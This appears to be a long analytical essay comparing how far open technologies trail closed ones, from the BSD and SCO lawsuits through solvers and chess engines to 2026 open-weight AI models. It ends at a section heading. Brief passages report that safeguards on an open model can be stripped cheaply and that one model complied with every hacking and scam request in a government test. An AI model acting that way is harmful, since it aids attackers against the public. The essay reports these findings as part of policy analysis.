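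The settlement confirmed that nearly all of the code was free, but it came after 22 months of uncertainty. FreeBSD, the volunteer project based on Net/2, then had to rebuild its system on the university's revised code. It released the new version in November 1994, eight months after Linux 1.0. BSD had the more mature networking code, but a company choosing a free Unix in 1993 had good reason to avoid BSD until the case was over.

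Torvalds started Linux in 1991, a year before the lawsuit, so the suit can't be the reason Linux exists, as supporters of BSD sometimes suggest. He did say in 1993 that he would probably not have written Linux if 386BSD, a free version of BSD for PCs, had been available when he started. Linux also supported cheap PC hardware better, and its developers merged outsiders' changes more quickly than 386BSD's did. The suit very likely delayed BSD by one or two years at a bad time, but nobody can say how many users BSD would otherwise have kept. It delayed open versions of Unix as a group only a little, if at all, because Linux was not involved in the case.

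The second lawsuit was over Linux. The SCO Group, which said it owned Unix, sued IBM in March 2003 for at least $1 billion and later raised its claim to $5 billion. It alleged that IBM had broken its Unix licence by putting protected code into Linux. SCO also wrote to about 1,500 large companies warning that they could be liable for using Linux, and offered them licences at $699 per processor.

SCO never proved its claims. In 2005 the judge called it "astonishing" that SCO had offered no competent evidence of copyright infringement after so many public accusations. In 2006 the court threw out most of SCO's examples of misused code because SCO had not identified them precisely enough. A jury decided in 2010 that Novell, not SCO, owned the Unix copyrights. By then SCO was bankrupt. IBM paid SCO's bankruptcy trustee $14.25 million in 2021 to end what remained of the case.

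If the suit discouraged users, the effect is hard to see. Linux kept spreading quickly among the world's 500 fastest computers in 2004 and 2005, when the accusations were loudest. But by 2003 Linux had rich companies behind it, whereas BSDi had been a start-up when it faced AT&T. IBM could afford eighteen years of litigation, and other companies promised to cover their customers' legal costs.

### The American debate over open weights in 2026

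The first American export control on an AI model restricted closed models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department was worried about a possible way around the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as available across borders. According to the Harvard Law Review, lawyers still disagree about whether a model's answer to a foreigner's question counts as an export. Fable 5 was on sale again by August, when Mozilla compared its price with those of open models.

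Officials had considered restricting Chinese open models since 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans, including an executive order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models. Another plan would have put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American suppliers may not sell to without a licence. Officials who feared stifling innovation stopped all these plans. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that a government committee had approved listing DeepSeek, but the administration held off to avoid friction with China.

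Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 revived the idea of restricting open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors. On 24 July more than 200 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic, signed Microsoft's letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The administration said it supported open weights but objected to what it called theft. It accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable, and the Treasury Secretary threatened sanctions, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

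In August the White House completed a voluntary scheme for testing new models before release. The scheme excludes open models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Mozilla said that over the summer Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". The administration could still change course, but by mid-October it had not listed any company for distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

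On 20 November two Republican committee chairmen in Congress, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results of an investigation into American companies that use Chinese models (announced in House Select Committee on China, *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models*, 2026). They compare these models to Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. They think models are worse in one respect, because a model is very hard to trace once a company has adapted it, renamed it and built it into other products. They also say that replacing such a model can take "months of work", which may make it a much smaller job than replacing Huawei's equipment.

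The chairmen want the government to support American open models and bar Chinese ones from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). There is evidence that the Chinese models carry risks. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and scams in an American government test, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. The security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned topics politically sensitive in China.

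Opponents of a ban point out that a company can run an open model on its own computers, so no data has to go to China. The signatories of the Microsoft letter argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* compares a ban to the high American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which it says raised prices. It also warns of retaliation. In December a software trade group also asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models, partly because the models lower costs (Dille 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Many of these companies sell or use services based on open models, so they have a lot to lose from a ban.

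Both sides tend to discuss restrictions as if they all did the same thing, but each would affect a different lag.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | What it could delay |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Includes Zhipu (Z.ai) but not DeepSeek | Future models, by limiting access to American chips and other supplies |
| Ban on American companies hosting Chinese models | Considered, not adopted | Use in the United States |
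| Ban in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure | Recommended by the chairmen | Use in those areas |
| Action against distillation | Sanctions threatened; Anthropic added technical defences in October | Future models that depend on it |

The Entity List does little to stop the use of open models. Zhipu, for example, was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2, and the coding services Cursor and Windsurf have both used its models. A ban on use could keep a hospital or an army contractor from depending on a Chinese model, but it would not stop a criminal who had downloaded it. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's latest model for a few thousand dollars of computing.

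### Can anyone control weights?

*“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, by the security specialist Alec Muffett, argues that attempts to control AI weights will fail, as earlier attempts to control technology did. He was responding to a report by the research organisation RAND on how developers should protect their weights from theft. AT&T licensed the Unix source code to universities on strict terms, but people there copied it and passed it around anyway. In Muffett's account, this control lasted from about 1975 to 1995, when Linux became a good enough replacement and Unix turned into a commodity. He says attempts to control cryptography and pirated music and films also failed. He advises companies to give technology away and keep improving it faster than everyone else, because those that rely on politicians and lawyers to protect their lead will lose it.

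Muffett is right that AT&T could not keep its code secret. But Torvalds and others wrote Linux themselves, without using leaked code, so better security at the universities would not have prevented it. By Muffett's own dates, control also lasted about twenty years, and keeping control of AI for that long would be an extraordinary success. In cryptography, the government barely delayed the spread of knowledge, but it kept weak encryption in ordinary products for years.

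Model weights are also easier to guard than PGP or RSA was. One person wrote the first version of PGP, and a mathematician could remember how RSA works. Only a few organisations can afford to train a leading AI model, and nobody can memorise its weights. A model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. A developer can limit how fast data leaves its systems and watch for a transfer that large.

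The best-known leaks happened after developers had given copies to outsiders. Meta's first Llama leaked after the company sent it to approved researchers, and in January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French laboratory, leaked one of Mistral's models. This resembles what happened to AT&T's code at the universities, and suggests that secrecy is hardest for a developer that shares its weights with many partners. Muffett also mentions people running models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 PCs, but that is the size of R1, which DeepSeek published on purpose. The example shows that a company cannot stop its competitors from releasing good models, but it does not show that the company cannot protect its own.

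Once a developer has published its weights, however, Muffett's pessimism is justified. Anyone with a connection of one gigabit per second can download those 1.4 terabytes in a little over three hours and then make more copies. Even the signatories of the Microsoft letter accept that released weights are beyond the developer's control, and Just Security, which favours restrictions, agrees that a ban cannot recall them. A developer can wait a year to release a closed model, but it cannot take back a released one if it then discovers a danger. A closed model can be withdrawn in a day, as Anthropic's were in June.

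A government can still affect the next model if it has power over the developer. Just Security notes that the Biden administration's export controls on weights covered only closed models, and argues that controls on open ones would be porous. American law has little direct power over DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. China's government has much more, and it has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. If it told the laboratories to stop publishing weights, open models would fall further behind closed ones until developers elsewhere took the laboratories' place.

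## Cases where the open version stayed behind, and typical imitation times

People remember how Linux overtook commercial Unix on servers, and how academic cryptographers worked out much of what GCHQ had kept secret, partly because the open side did well. Open versions of some other software have trailed closed ones for decades. Mathematical optimisation and computer chess are good test cases because independent testers have measured open and closed programs on the same scale for many years. An open chess program now leads, but open optimisation programs are still far behind on the hardest problems.

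### Optimisation solvers

An optimisation solver is a program that finds the best plan within given limits. Airlines use solvers to schedule crews, and electricity companies use them to decide which power stations to run. Many of these problems are mixed-integer, which means some of the answers must be whole numbers, such as the number of depots a company should build.

Suppose a company has $14 million to build depots. Depots A, B, C and D would cost $5, $7, $4 and $3 million and earn $8, $11, $6 and $4 million. A solver first allows partly built depots. The best plan is then to build A, B and half of C, which earns $22 million, so no plan with only whole depots can earn more. The solver next splits the problem into plans without C, which can earn at most $21.7 million even with fractions, and plans with C, which can earn at most $21.9 million. A plan with only whole depots earns a whole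 number of millions, so it can earn at most $21 million. Building B, C and D costs exactly $14 million and earns $21 million, which proves that no plan is better without trying all 16 combinations.

The standard test problems have up to about a million variables, and a fast solver needs a large collection of techniques for simplifying them and ruling out cases early. The leading commercial solvers have long been Gurobi, IBM's CPLEX and FICO's Xpress. Licences typically cost tens of thousands of dollars a year, according to Parzen, Hall and colleagues, in *Optimization solvers*. The best-known open solvers are CBC, SCIP and HiGHS. (SCIP's source code was public for years, but companies could not use it freely until late 2022.)

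Hans Mittelmann, a mathematician at Arizona State University, has compared solvers since the 1990s. If a solver takes tᵢ seconds on problem i, its average over N problems is

(∏ (tᵢ + 10))^(1/N) − 10

The extra ten seconds keep tiny differences on very easy problems from dominating the result. The table divides each open solver's average by that of the fastest closed solver in the same test. The 2011 and 2017 figures come from the talk *Benchmarking Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2019), and the later ones from an update of it (Mittelmann, 2026).

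| Test | Fastest closed solver | HiGHS | SCIP | CBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2011, 87 problems | Gurobi | – | 4.9 | 8.8 |
| September 2017, same 87 problems | Gurobi | – | 9.3 | 32 |
| 2023, 240 harder problems | Gurobi | 8.8 | 10.9 | 16.3 |
| Late 2025 or early 2026, same 240 problems | COPT | 7.4 | 9.9 | – |

The open solvers improved between 2011 and 2017. CBC solved 53 of the 87 problems in 2017, up from 41. But Gurobi improved faster and solved all 87. The ratios for 2017 and 2023 are not comparable, because the problems changed. Open solvers also run out of time more often on the harder set. Each problem they fail to solve is scored as if they had solved it right at the time limit, so the ratios understate how far behind the open solvers are.

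HiGHS has lost ground since 2023 to COPT, a closed solver from the Chinese company Cardinal Operations. It took 5.7 times as long as COPT in 2023 and 7.4 times as long in the latest test. Another run, which *Visualizations of Mittelmann benchmarks* dates to 30 November 2025, gave a ratio of 6.6. HiGHS and SCIP seem to have gained a little since 2023 because Gurobi withdrew and the comparison is now with COPT, which took 1.54 times as long as Gurobi in 2023.

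We can turn this ratio into a rough lag in years. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Thorsten Koch and colleagues, 2022) found that better algorithms alone made mixed-integer solvers about 50 times as fast over those two decades, which is a doubling every 3.5 years. At this rate, a solver that takes 7.4 times as long is about ten years behind (3.5 × log₂ 7.4). If progress has slowed since 2020, the lag is longer.

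Commercial companies have made the gap harder to measure. At a conference in 2018, Gurobi advertised its solver as 2.69 times as fast as CPLEX and 5.51 times as fast as Xpress, based on 99 problems it had picked itself. On all 240 problems, Mittelmann's figures were 1.48 and 2.01. Gurobi apologised, but IBM and FICO, which make CPLEX and Xpress, still told Mittelmann to remove their results. Gurobi withdrew in August 2024, as Mittelmann notes in *Benchmarks for Optimization Software*, so his public results since then have not shown how far open solvers are behind Gurobi. The company said that many of the test sets were too small and that the organisers lacked the resources to detect solvers tuned to the test problems. Many commercial licences also forbid customers to publish comparisons.

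Closed rivals have caught up much faster than open ones. Former CPLEX developers founded Gurobi and had a working solver within 18 months, after nine months of programming. By 2011 it was faster than CPLEX on a single processor core. According to *An overview of mathematical programming solvers*, COPT, which Cardinal launched in 2019, was close to Gurobi four years later. Open solvers have had too few experts, and closed companies hire away the ones they have. Secrecy can't be their main obstacle, since closed rivals caught up despite it.

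*What's new in HiGHS, and thanks to JuMP for its support!* (Hall, 2025) describes how HiGHS, an open solver, lost two developers to companies. Leona Gottwald wrote its mixed-integer solver between 2020 and 2022, and it has been the best open one since 2021. Gottwald then joined FICO, and the solver had not become any faster by November 2025, because nobody remaining on the team had the right expertise. A commercial company had already hired the author of another part of HiGHS. *Evaluating Optimization Software* (Mittelmann, 2023) reports that Huawei bought MIPCL, a strong non-commercial solver.

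Around 2022, the HiGHS team was asking donors for $141,000 to fund a year's work. It has since found more support, including a one-year grant from the Breakthrough Energy Foundation, announced in *JuMP and HiGHS join forces to improve open energy modeling* (Lubin, Coffrin and colleagues, 2026). The team used the foundation's money to hire Mark Turner, who spent fifteen months getting the mixed-integer solver to use several processor cores at once (Hall, *What's new in HiGHS?*, 2026).

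Nvidia's open solver, cuOpt, shows how much faster an open solver can improve when it has a rich funder. It runs on Nvidia's graphics chips, so Nvidia has the same reason to give it away as IBM had to improve Linux. GAMS's *Expanding the Focus* (2026) measures how quickly solvers find good plans for 233 problems. The score is a solver's average distance from the best possible plan over ten minutes, with the distance counted as 2 while it has no plan. For example, if a solver has no plan for the first minute, a plan 10% off the best for the next four, and the best plan for the last five, its score is (2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 + 0 × 5) ÷ 10 = 0.24.

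cuOpt's typical score on one type of Nvidia computer improved tenfold, from 0.0887 in March 2026 to 0.0088 by October. That beat the average of 0.0122 for three commercial solvers, COPT, CPLEX and Xpress, whose results GAMS had to pool because of licence rules. But cuOpt proved that its plan was the best possible for only 86 problems, compared with 128 for HiGHS and 144 to 212 in the pooled commercial results. An open solver may now be the better choice for a delivery company that needs a good route in the next minute, but closed solvers are still well ahead on problems that need a proof.

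Open solvers are also competitive on problems without whole-number decisions. *Strongly Monotone Central Path Equations for Quadratic Cone Programs* (2026) introduces CPO3, apparently an open solver, which solved 396 of 435 linear problems, while CPLEX solved 376. However, CPO3's lead comes from 49 electricity grid problems, of which it solved all and CPLEX solved 21. CPLEX did slightly better on the rest.

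### Chess engines

A chess engine is a program that chooses moves. Testers have engines play thousands of games against each other and calculate an Elo rating for each one. An engine rated d points above its opponent should win this share of the points, with a draw counting as half a point:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 100 points corresponds to 64%.

In early 2005 Fruit, one of the strongest chess engines, was open. Its author, Fabien Letouzey, closed the code later that year. In December Vasik Rajlich released Rybka, a closed engine that soon took the lead. In June 2006 Rybka became the first engine to pass 2,900 on the main Swedish rating list, where Fruit's newest version was rated 2,842 that November. By September 2008 Rybka had reached 3,238. It won four straight world championships from 2007 to 2010, but in February 2011 it lost to Houdini, another closed engine, according to The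 Register's *Chess crown stripped in plagiarism furore* (2011).

That June the International Computer Games Association ruled that Rajlich had plagiarised Fruit and another open engine, Crafty. Levy (2011, *Rybka Disqualified and Banned from World Computer Chess Championships*) announced that the association's board had voted 5–0 to take away Rybka's titles and ban Rajlich for life. Rajlich denied that Rybka contained other people's game-playing code. The computer scientist Søren Riis defended him, arguing that most engine programmers had learned from Fruit and had done so legally (Riis, 2012, *A Gross Miscarriage of Justice in Computer Chess (part two)*). Riis had a point that such borrowing was common, and Robert Hyatt, who wrote Crafty, was one of the three people who prepared the report against Rybka. But the championship rules required programmers to name the sources of any code they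 had built on. In 2015 the ethics commission of the international chess federation ruled against the association over the lifetime ban.

Ideas also moved from closed engines to open ones. In 2009 anonymous programmers published IPPOLIT, an open engine that Rajlich said they had made by reverse-engineering Rybka. Robert Houdart, who wrote the closed engine Houdini, then acknowledged taking many ideas from IPPOLIT and its relatives. Within about five years, some of the same ideas had probably moved from an open engine to a closed one, back to an open one and then to another closed one.

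Stockfish, the open engine that eventually overtook them all, appeared in 2008. Its progress sped up in 2013, when its developers began using Fishtest, a system that tests every proposed change by having the new version play the old one on volunteers' computers. The developers accept a change only if the results show that it helps. Small improvements matter, since fifty gains of 2 Elo points add up to 100, but detecting them takes many games. A 2-point gain raises the expected score from 50% to only about 50.3%. If half the games are draws, the random error after N games is about 35% ÷ √N, so it takes around 60,000 games for the gain to be twice the error. Volunteers can play that many quick games in a day or so.

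Stockfish gained about 120 points in its first year with Fishtest. In May 2014 it won the Top Chess Engine Championship, the leading contest between engines, about eight years after Rybka took the lead. Closed engines won three of the next four seasons, but Stockfish has won every season since 2020.

Open engines caught up with another closed engine much more quickly. In December 2017 the AI company DeepMind reported that AlphaZero, a neural network that learned by playing against itself, had beaten Stockfish by 28 wins to none, with 72 draws. DeepMind described the method but never released the program. Volunteers used the description to build Leela Chess Zero and lent their computers to train it. It won the same championship in May 2019, 17 months after DeepMind's announcement. Stockfish added a small neural network in 2020.

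In November 2026 the open engine Stockfish led the standard rating list of CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, but closed engines were not far behind. CCRL also rates engines on Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting position. On that list, the closed engine Torch was rated 4,090 and Stockfish 4,081 in December 2025, a difference within the margin of error (*The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (27th December)*, 2025). By September 2026, the open engines Reckless and Stockfish were rated 4,101 and 4,093, and Torch was rated 4,081 (Banks, 2026, *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*).

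### Desktop Linux and office software

In October 2008 the historian Martin Campbell-Kelly wrote in Communications of the ACM that open source enthusiasts might expect to see Microsoft humbled and Linux on every desktop, but said, "Personally, I wouldn't bet on it." He argued that free code would not change most customers' total costs very much, because writing code made up only 10–15% of the cost of a software product and most of the rest went to things like marketing and support.

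He was right about the desktop. StatCounter, which counts visits to websites, put Linux's share of desktop and laptop use at under 1% in early 2009 and around 4% in 2025. He also correctly expected traditional software companies to adopt open source methods. Microsoft released much of its .NET programming system as open source in 2014 and bought GitHub, the main site for sharing open code, in 2018. But he did not foresee that ordinary people would come to use Linux through Android phones, which run on it. The first one went on sale the month his article appeared.

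These market shares are poor evidence about capability. Desktop Linux uses essentially the same kernel as most servers. Most people use the system that came with their computer, and many need programs that exist only for Windows or macOS. Since 1993 the volunteer project Wine has been rebuilding the Windows programming interface so that Windows programs can run on Linux. It made much faster progress with games after Valve, which runs the game store Steam, began paying for the work and released its own version, Proton, in 2018. Valve wanted to sell games without depending on Microsoft. Linux's share of Steam users was below 1% in 2018 and passed 3% in October 2025.

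Open office software has lagged behind Microsoft Office in both capability and use. Sun Microsystems released the source code of the office suite OpenOffice in 2000. In January 2007 Microsoft expanded Excel's spreadsheets from 65,536 rows to 1,048,576, and OpenOffice matched this four years later, in January 2011. Most people never need that many rows and are more likely to have trouble with files from colleagues who use Microsoft Office. Microsoft did not publish full descriptions of its older file formats until 2008, so outsiders had to work out much of the detail from example files.

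Even a small error rate is annoying when people exchange many documents. Suppose an office worker receives 20 files a week, and 2% of files show visible damage in the open program. The chance that all 20 display correctly is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so about one week in three includes at least one damaged file. The worker can avoid this by using the same program as everyone else, which is a reason to do so even if the open program is equally good at everything else.

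The city of Munich moved about 15,000 computers to Linux and open office software over roughly ten years. In 2017 its council voted to return to Windows, partly because of compatibility problems, though political leadership had also changed. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein has been moving about 30,000 workplaces to LibreOffice, a successor to OpenOffice, since 2024. That migration will help show whether compatibility has improved enough.

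### What separates the outcomes

Four conditions help explain these results. An open project does better if its users can also improve the software, if people can work on separate parts, if a computer can quickly check whether a change helps, and if somebody pays for the work.

| Software | Users who can improve it | Separate parts | Quick automatic test | Funding | Open version in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
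| Server Linux | Many | Yes | For many jobs | Large | Dominant |
| Chess engines | Many | Yes | Yes | Small, plus donated computing | Slightly ahead |
| Mixed-integer solvers | Few | Yes | Slow | Small until recently | About 7 times as slow |
| Desktop Linux | Few | Yes | Not for ease of use | Moderate | Capable, little used |
| Office software | Few | Poorly | Not for ease of use | Moderate, from changing sponsors | Behind, little used |

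The publisher Tim O'Reilly emphasises how a program is divided up. He recalls that OpenOffice never built much of a community because it was one large, tightly connected program, while the Apache web server had a small core to which anyone could add features. This may explain some of the difference, but it does not explain why open solvers stayed behind. Parzen and colleagues say that mixed-integer solvers are well suited to teamwork, yet the one in HiGHS had a single author for years.

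Solvers also show that a good automatic test is not enough for an open version to catch up. A full run of Mittelmann's 240 problems can take up to 480 hours of computer time, since each problem has a two-hour limit. Companies that make closed solvers also have test problems from their customers, which open developers usually cannot get. Testing a chess engine, by contrast, takes only the rules of chess and many short games.

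Money seems to help most where the other conditions are missing. After Nvidia and Valve started paying, problems on which volunteers had made slow progress moved forward within months or a few years. Chess is an exception, because Stockfish caught up with little money, but its volunteers donated enormous amounts of computing. We can't tell how much each condition matters from only five cases, all chosen with the results already known.

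### How long rivals usually take

Economists have studied larger samples of imitation, mostly of manufactured products. For *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner collected companies' figures for 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. From the start of research to launch, imitating a product cost on average about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long.

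Imitation costs varied widely around the averages. In about half the cases, the imitator's cost was either below 40% or above 90% of the original cost. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the first company had know-how that its rivals lacked. Patents typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%, and competitors had copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

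The 70% figure covers only the time an imitator spends on the work. The lag also depends on when the imitator starts. Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, asked 100 American companies in 13 industries how soon rivals usually learned about their new products and processes. Rivals typically knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew how it worked in detail within about a year of its development. They learned from employees who changed jobs, from suppliers and customers, from conversations between engineers, from patents, and by taking products apart.

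Together, these results show how a copy can arrive soon after the original. Suppose a company spends three years developing a product, and a rival hears about it after 18 months. If the rival then takes 70% as long, or 2.1 years, it finishes 3.6 years after the first company started, a lag of only about seven months. If the rival instead waits until it can buy the product, as AMD did with Intel's 386, the lag is at least 2.1 years.

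Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887–1986*, measured the time between the first sale and the arrival of competitors for 46 major new products. That time fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. They attribute the drop largely to knowledge and skilled people moving more easily between companies, and to more companies being able to enter new markets.

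All three studies are old, and the first two rely on companies' own estimates. Agarwal and Gort count a competitor as soon as it enters the market, even if its product is worse. Their sample consists of important products, which attract more competitors than obscure ones do. Most importantly, the studies measure how quickly companies that kept their results for themselves matched each other. COPT fits these averages well because it came close to Gurobi within four years of its launch. But predicting from the same averages when open solvers would catch up would have been wrong by many years.

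## How far open-weight AI models are behind closed ones

The best open-weight models of 2026 were usually three to seven months behind the best closed models that the public could use. That lag is short compared with the twelve years Linux took to match DTrace, or the roughly ten years between open optimisation solvers and the fastest closed one. But estimates range from about two to ten months, sometimes for the same model, because they measure different things.

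Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, it reported that the best open model had trailed the best closed one by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months, or 8 points. Its 2024 estimate was about a year, but the drop from that to three months came mostly from a change of method. The three-month average includes 2023 and 2024, and it would be higher if the index had shown a one-year lag for most of that time.

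*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the top model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Some people quote this figure for the gap between open and closed models, but the two comparisons differ because some Chinese models are closed and the best open models of 2023 and 2024 were often American.

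### One model, six lags

Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and several groups tested it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), covered only hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the industry analysis firm SemiAnalysis tested how well models work as agents, which carry out long tasks such as programming or web research by themselves.

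| Who compared GLM-5.2, and on what | Closed models at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai itself, on coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months at most |
| AISI, on short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| CAISI, on hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, on all its tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, on agent tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
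| AISI, on a simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The length of the task explains some of the difference. AISI's 70 short tasks each test one skill, such as finding a flaw in a website. Its simulated attack has 32 steps across a company network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. It's unclear from the results whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to follow a long plan. AISI has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, so it considers the longer lag less certain.

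Z.ai's claim also differs from CAISI's result because CAISI used PortBench, a programming test that it wrote and kept private. Each model has to rewrite a working program in another programming language, and its score is the share of hidden checks the new version passes. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, a model four months older, although Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 above Opus 4.7.

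### Public and private tests

The measured gap between open and closed models seems to depend on both whether a test is private and how hard it is. On GPQA Diamond, a public set of difficult science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%. Developers can train models for a public test, but GPQA is also nearly saturated, so it could not show much of a gap even if nobody had done so. ExploitBench is also public but much harder. Models have to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

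A larger comparison in 2026 used 17 tests, nine public and eight private. For each test, it measured the time from when a closed model first passed a given score, such as 50%, to when an open model did. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. In 2026 the lag was four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones.

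Tuning to public tests may explain much of this difference, and some public questions may also end up in the training data. Private tests may also understate open models' ability, because people who run them often avoid sending their questions to a Chinese developer and instead use a copy of the model on another company's servers, which may not work as well. All three general reasoning tests were private, so the type of question may also have played a part. The closed side had an advantage on at least one private test, because OpenAI had access to much of the mathematics test FrontierMath.

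Faulty copies can't explain CAISI's results, though. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checked that it could reproduce Z.ai's published scores on two tests. The lag is therefore probably longer on unfamiliar work than on public tests, but "twice as long" is a rough estimate. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

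### Release days and ordinary days

An open model's lag is usually shortest on the day its weights come out. It then grows by one day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and 93 days behind on 3 December, although neither it nor the closed model it had matched had changed.

If a model is L₀ days behind at release and remains the best open model for T days, its average lag over that time is

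L₀ + T/2

If an open model is 64 days behind at release and the next better one arrives 90 days later, the lag grows by a day each day in between and averages 109 days. A headline giving the lag at release and Epoch's average over every day can therefore differ by more than a month and both be right. Release-day lags also vary a lot between models. Raschka's figures are 71 days for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, 130 for DeepSeek's R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Ergo.

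A new closed model usually widens the gap in scores immediately but leaves the lag in time unchanged. Mozilla reports that the best open model was only 5 points behind on Epoch's index on 1 September. Raschka dates Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 to the same day.

### What a few months amount to

Closed models are improving fast enough for a four-month lag to matter. Mozilla's estimate of a 4.4-month lag, based on data from the evaluation group METR, means that the best closed models can complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as the best open ones can. If a closed model succeeds at 12-hour tasks half the time, an open one succeeds equally often at tasks of about 7 hours. A company that wants to hand over a full day's work will notice the difference, but one whose tasks take two hours may hardly notice it.

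Progress in closed models also seems to have sped up. On Epoch's index, the leading score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by November, so the rate since April was more than 2 points a month. The comparison is rough because Epoch recalculates its index as it adds tests, but at the faster rate, the same lag in months produces about twice the gap in points.

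Averages also hide how much the gap varies between kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench, which tests models on command-line tasks, Mozilla reports scores of 88.3 for Kimi K3 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On professional knowledge work, Fable 5 was 92 Elo points ahead of K3, so graders should prefer its work about 63% of the time. The gap was much larger in a test of finding several facts hidden in a million-token text, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro found 89% of them and DeepSeek's V4-Pro found 41%.

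K3 was also far behind in hacking. It scored 32.2% overall in a preliminary assessment that CAISI (2026) and AISI published in July, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026).

Tests don't measure some of the differences that users notice between open and closed models. *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) finds that open models handle long inputs less well and that users have to restart them more often. K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own set of agent tests, but they still prefer to work with Fable. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the tests. One team's preference is weak evidence, but it casts some doubt on the scores because the same team produced them.

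The lag also depends on the user's hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. Mozilla puts the best model that fits on one such card 23 points below the leading model on Artificial Analysis's index, compared with 10 points for the best one that fits on a single server. People who can't afford the hardware for the largest open models therefore have to wait longer for the same performance, or pay a company to run those models.

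Many customers will accept a model that is somewhat behind if it costs less. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated a cost of $6.12 for GLM-5.2.

### How followers keep up

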